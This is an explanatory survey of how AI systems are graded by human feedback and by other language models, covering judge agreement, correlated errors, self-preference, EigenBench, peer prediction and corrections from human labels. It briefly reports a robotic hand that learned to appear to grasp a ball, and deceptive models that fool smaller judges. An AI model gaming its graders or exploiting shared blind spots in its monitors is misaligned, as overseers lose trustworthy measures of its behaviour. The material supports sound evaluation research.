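The gain over a single stage is βd log k, so it is largest where overoptimization is worst. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage. It must fail at some point, because it implies that adding stages increases the gain without limit.

New comparisons cannot correct errors made by the people doing the comparing. Gao and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball when it was not.

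## AI judges that agree with each other

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so evaluators often use a language model as the grader. In a model-graded evaluation, the judge model receives a transcript of what the tested model wrote or did and a rubric that defines good and bad behaviour. Its verdict may be a "pass" or "fail", a score out of 10, or a preference for one of two responses. In a test of sycophancy, for example, the rubric might define a fail as any response that endorses a user's false claim. The tested model's score is then the share of responses that pass.

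Evaluators can decide whether to trust an AI judge's verdicts by having people grade a sample of the same transcripts and measuring how often the judge agrees with them. Alternatively, they can use a consistency check, in which they give each transcript to several judge models and trust the verdicts on which the models agree.

### Comparing a judge with people

*Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 judge models with human annotators on 1,994 samples. The judges could compare each response with a correct reference answer, which makes grading easier than in most alignment evaluations.

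Simply counting matching verdicts can make a judge look better than it is. If people pass 90% of the transcripts, a judge that passes everything matches them 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the rate at which two graders would agree by chance, given how often each uses each verdict. For the judge that passes everything, observed and expected agreement are both 90%, so κ is 0.

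*Reliability Without Validity* audited 21 judges from nine providers across about 541,000 judgments and found that raw agreement exceeded kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, by 33 to 41 percentage points. Judges that gave the same verdict when asked again could still have a severe position bias, meaning that their preference depended on which response came first.

### EigenBench

For some traits, people disagree about the right verdict. One person may find a response kind, while another finds it fawning. Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, therefore use the consensus of a group of models as the measure itself. They start with a group of models, a set of everyday questions (mostly from the internet forum Reddit) and a "constitution", a list of criteria that describes a value system such as universal kindness or deep ecology. The method then has four steps:

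1. Two models respond to a question without knowing the criteria.
2. Another model reads the constitution, comments on each response and picks the better one or declares a tie. It repeats the comparison with the responses in the opposite order, and if its preference flips, the result counts as a tie.
3. A statistical model fitted to all the verdicts estimates Tᵢⱼ, the share of its trust that judge i places in model j. Each judge's shares add up to 1.
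4. The score tⱼ of each model is the trust it receives from all the judges, weighted by the judges' own scores:

tⱼ = Σ tᵢTᵢⱼ

The definition is circular but has a unique solution if the scores must add up to 1. PageRank ranks web pages in a similar way, giving more weight to links from highly ranked pages.

The weighting assumes a model that follows the constitution better is also a better judge of whether others follow it. Chang and colleagues accept that this depends on the trait. They expect kind models to be good judges of kindness, but plainspoken models may be no better than others at judging plainspokenness.

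The assumption would fail if, for example, models A and B flattered users and gave flattery high marks for kindness, while model C was actually kind.

| | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Judge B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Judge C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Simple average | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Weighted score | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The kind model comes last either way, but weighting lowers its score further, because A and B gain influence from each other's approval.

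Chang and colleagues collected human judgments of the same models and found that these closely matched EigenBench's. The method could also recover the ranking of models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, without the answer key. The human comparison is better evidence about values than the GPQA result, because models that know the right answer to a science question have a reason to agree on it. But the comparison would have to be repeated for other value systems and for new models, which might share preferences that people do not.

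### How often models make the same mistake

Agreement among models is strong evidence only if they rarely make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using more than 350 language models and two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

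| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both were wrong | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often. On HELM, a rise of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy was associated with an increase of about 5 percentage points in agreement, compared with about 2 for a shared company. Two HELM models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

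Random guessing is a low baseline because question writers try to make some wrong options tempting. When two people who know a little about a subject both answer wrongly, they would also pick the same wrong option more than a third of the time. The 60% figure therefore shows that agreement between these models was weaker evidence of a correct answer than it would have been if their errors were independent, but not that their common training was the only cause of the shared errors.

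### Judges that favour similar models

Shared errors also affect the scores of a single judge. Suppose a judge would answer 80% of questions correctly, and marks a response correct whenever it matches the judge's own answer. It grades a weaker model that is right on 60% of the questions, all of which the judge also gets right. Both are wrong on another 20%. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the weaker model's measured accuracy is 72%, when its true accuracy is 60%.

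The judge then grades a stronger model, which is right on 90% of the questions, including all those the judge gets right. Both are right on 80% of the questions and make the same mistake on 6%, so the judge scores the model at 86%. The true gap between the two models is 30 percentage points, but the judge's scores differ by only 14. Kim and colleagues found this pattern on the leaderboards, where judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

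Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, separated similarity from accuracy. Their measure of similarity, CAPA, has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but its expected agreement comes from the accuracies of the two models:

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (k − 1)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer, and k is the number of options. Two models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions should agree on about 65% of them if their errors are independent. If they agree on 80%, their CAPA is (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.42.

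Nine judge models then graded 39 models' written answers to difficult exam questions as right or wrong, without seeing an answer key. Each judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation arose because accurate models tend to be more similar to capable judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for every judge.

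In one case, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. Leaderboards often leave the judge out of the ranking so that it can't favour itself, but this doesn't stop it from favouring similar models.

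Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. If this trend has continued, panels of the best current models would offer less independent confirmation than panels of older ones, although each member would make fewer mistakes.

### Eight AI reviewers and 1,404 papers

A more recent study, *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), tested a panel on peer review, a task without an answer key. Up to eight models from different families reviewed 1,404 papers submitted to machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. The study compared their reviews with those human reviewers had written at the time.

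Each model's scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as well as another human reviewer's did. But the combined scores of all eight models agreed with human ratings only as well as the combined scores of 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers would. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as people's. Together, the eight models' reviews missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

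When the models read one another's reviews, their scores moved closer together but no closer to the human scores, according to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026). An evaluator who measured only agreement would have concluded that sharing reviews had worked. Wei and colleagues also tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

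In another experiment, nine models each decided whether to accept papers submitted to a conference. When they read AI reviews, all nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers, compared with 5.8% when they read the human reviews. This comparison favours the human reviews, because the conference had used those reviews to reach its decisions.

The standard throughout is human judgment, not the true quality of the papers. The main count of missed weaknesses ignores problems that only the models noticed, and human reviewers can all make the same mistakes too. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) found that AI reviews did better than reviews by well-paid human experts on every measure. But *Is AI review better than human review?* (Li, 2026) points out that one of the judges was ChatGPT, which may prefer AI reviews because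 AI systems think alike. The other judges were former editors, who had not read the papers as closely as a reviewer would.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) avoided this dispute by planting 100 known errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 of them and the worst found 30, while all the systems together found 93. Pooling helped because the systems found different errors, and an error counted as found if any one system reported it. A majority vote would have discarded any error that only one or two systems noticed. Litvak did not count false alarms, though, and a pooled list will usually contain more of them. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

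### Hard questions or a common bias

Language models may fail on the same questions because those questions are hard, just as every student in a class can fail the same exam question without copying. Question difficulty could explain much of the agreement between models.

Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, gives figures for this objection. Across 27,842 questions, the median CAPA between pairs of models was 0.498. Zinner then allowed for difficulty using a standard model from educational testing:

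P(model answers correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. After this adjustment, the median correlation between the models' remaining errors was −0.018, which is practically zero. On 1,500 new questions put to ten models, a small positive dependence remained. Models that failed together showed almost no tendency to come from the same developer.

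The adjustment probably removes too much of the correlation, because it estimates a question's difficulty from the same models' answers. If every model shares a misconception about a question, they all get it wrong, and the formula counts the question as difficult. The remaining correlation then doesn't reflect the misconception. Zinner warns that a small remaining correlation doesn't prove that models are independent.

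A comparison with people is more informative, because a paper that is hard to assess should be hard for human reviewers too. The AI reviewers' errors were at least twice as correlated as those of people who had reviewed the same papers, which suggests that difficulty is not the whole explanation. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) also found that errors leaned in one direction. All nine of its judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. In half of the mistakes on those 51 items, the judge chose the label "contradiction", which was correct for only 16.5% of items overall. Hard questions alone would not explain this preference.

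When AI judges agree on a wrong verdict, the cause doesn't make the verdict any less wrong, but it affects what to do next. If the judges share a bias, adding a judge without it can help. If the questions are too hard for all of them, the evaluator needs more capable judges or a different source of information.

### Models that approve their own work

Developers often have one model both produce an answer and check it, as when a coding assistant writes a change to a program and then reviews it. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, measured how consistent ten models were across these two roles, using 491 concepts from general, medical and financial tests. They asked a model to produce something with a certain property, then asked the same model whether its output had that property. In one test, the model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none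 of the above" became correct, and then answer the rewritten question.

Consistency varied widely between models and tests. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the average was 0.89 when models gave a valid example of a concept and 0.60 when they listed several examples.

Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared the scores with physician-confirmed errors that models had made in realistic clinical cases. More consistent models tended to repeat more of these errors, even after controlling for the models' results on ordinary tests. The study covered only ten models and medicine-related tasks, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere, and it doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes. One possible explanation is that a model that consistently misinterprets a symptom will make the same mistake when giving advice and when reviewing it, while a less consistent model might detect the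 error on review.

### What disagreement proves

When two judges give different answers to a yes/no question, one of them must be wrong, but they can also agree and both be wrong. Suppose they judge 100 transcripts and differ on 20. Exactly one judge is wrong on each of those 20, so together they have made at least 20 errors, and at least one judge has made 10 or more. Both could also be wrong on the other 80, which would bring the total to 180. If the judges never differ, the total could be as low as zero or as high as 200.

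Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, describes this asymmetry and uses it to build alarms for panels of judges. An evaluator first chooses a minimum accuracy. A program then checks whether any possible answer key would put every judge at or above that minimum. If none would, at least one judge must be below it.

Totals alone can trigger such an alarm. If one judge passes 90 of 100 transcripts and another passes 30, they must disagree on at least 60, and one of them is wrong each time. If both were at least 75% accurate, they would make at most 50 errors between them, so at least one judge must be less accurate than that. The alarm does not show which judge is weaker.

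Corrada-Emmanuel's *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) says that the alarms produce no false positives, which holds only if each question has a right answer. Human experts agreed on only about 80% of the comparisons in MT-Bench, a popular test for judges. Two judges who differ on such comparisons may both have reasonable preferences.

### When disagreement equals error

If the classifiers are also calibrated as a group, disagreement gives an estimate of the error rate instead of a minimum. Jiang and colleagues proved this in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2022) for classifiers that come from repeated runs of the same random training procedure. Under that condition, the average disagreement between two runs equals the average error of one run.

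Calibration here means that the share of runs giving an answer matches how often that answer is right. Take all the yes/no questions to which a share q of the runs answers "yes". Two randomly chosen runs disagree on such a question with probability

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

If the group is calibrated, "yes" is the correct answer to a share q of the questions on which a share q of the runs answer "yes". A run is wrong if it answers "no" when the correct answer is "yes", which has probability q(1 − q), or the reverse, which has the same probability. The error rate is therefore 2q(1 − q), the same as the rate at which two runs disagree. When 70% of the runs answer "yes", both rates are 42%.

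The theorem's weakness is that it assumes calibration, which requires an answer to be right whenever every run gives it. If 10% of the runs' unanimous answers are wrong, their disagreement on those questions is zero but their error rate is 10%. The theorem therefore assumes that the runs make no unanimous errors. An evaluator would want to test that assumption, but doing so requires ground truth, and a group of models that is calibrated on familiar questions may not be calibrated on new ones.

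### Discounting correlated judges

Evaluators can at least avoid counting the same evidence several times. The variance formula for ensembles gives the number of independent judges that a panel is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) applied this to a panel that checks product descriptions for online shops, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) applied it to ten open models that compared pairs of responses.

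| Panel | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | About 0.2 | 3.5 |

A panel with a small effective number can still be useful. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE*, which combined different models and prompts, were more accurate together than any one of them alone. Judges from the same model family had a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for judges from different families, so another family added more than another prompt did. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that shared errors persisted across families, prompt styles and training seeds.

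Discounting correlated votes can change an evaluation's conclusion. If ten judges each compare two systems on 100 pairs of responses, they produce 1,000 votes, and a test that treats these votes as independent makes a small difference look certain. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* recommends treating each pair as a single observation. This makes the stated uncertainty more accurate but doesn't change the verdicts. Measuring the correlation between the judges' errors also requires items with known answers.

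A more ambitious approach uses the pattern of dependence among judges to change the verdict. Balasubramanian's *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* gives an example in which two of three judges tend to agree when the right label is 0 and to disagree when it is 1. If both vote for 1, a majority vote returns 1. Yet their agreement is evidence for 0, and it may outweigh the votes if each judge is only slightly better than chance. Ising models, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets, can represent such dependence. Without ground-truth labels, though, the data may fit several explanations of why the judges agree.

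### Peer prediction

Economists developed peer prediction as a way to reward honest reports that nobody can verify. Instead of rewarding agreement, it rewards a report for helping to predict someone else's report:

score = log₂ P(B's answer | A's answer) − log₂ P(B's answer)

Two judges who pass every transcript always agree but score zero, since anyone could predict the second verdict without seeing the first. On questions where yes and no are equally common answers, two judges who are each right 80% of the time and make errors independently score about 0.1 bits on average.

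Qiu and colleagues applied peer prediction to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), using a small model to supply the probabilities. Ordinary judge models did worse than random guessing when they graded deceptive models 5 to 20 times their own size. Peer prediction still favoured honest answers when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. Training with it as the reward also restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost through malicious training.

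These results are more encouraging than those for simple agreement, but peer prediction can also reward shared errors. Suppose half of the responses are long, and two judges pass exactly the long ones. Each judge's verdict then predicts the other's perfectly, and they score 1 bit, ten times as much as the two independent judges. Peer prediction generally makes honesty a participant's best policy when the others are honest. It does not guarantee that they will all be honest if they share another signal that is easier to predict.

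### Small samples of human labels

A modest number of human labels can correct errors that a panel of AI judges cannot detect. AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, studied judges that decide whether an AI system's feedback on a student's program is valid. According to its *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, the judges accepted more than 96% of valid outputs but caught fewer than 25% of invalid ones. Majority voting helped only slightly.

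Majority voting does little here because each judge is usually wrong about invalid outputs, like Condorcet's jurors on misleading cases. AICET proposes a minority veto, in which a few objections are enough to reject an output. If 14 judges err independently, and each catches 25% of invalid outputs and wrongly rejects 4% of valid ones, then rejecting any output with at least two objections would catch about 90% of invalid outputs and wrongly reject about 11% of valid ones. Real judges with correlated errors would do worse, and a veto cannot catch an invalid output if no judge objects to it.

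Evaluators who only need an overall score can correct it without fixing each verdict. If human labels show how often a judge passes valid and invalid outputs, then

true share valid = (share passed − pass rate for invalid) / (pass rate for valid − pass rate for invalid)

If the judge passes 96% of valid outputs and 75% of invalid ones, a system whose outputs are 90% valid would appear to score 93.9%, and one whose outputs are 70% valid would appear to score 89.7%. The formula recovers the true figures, but it divides by 0.21, the difference between the two pass rates. Any error in the measured pass rates therefore grows almost fivefold, and a very small sample of labels may not be enough.

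AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a correction that uses a regression model fitted to labelled data. On feedback for 366 high-school Python programs, the largest error in the estimated scores was 1.2%, half that of the best ensemble of 14 models. The correction may not carry over to a new system, because a judge's leniency depends partly on how similar the tested model is to the judge. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend using ground truth to calibrate the error rates for each pair of judge and tested model.
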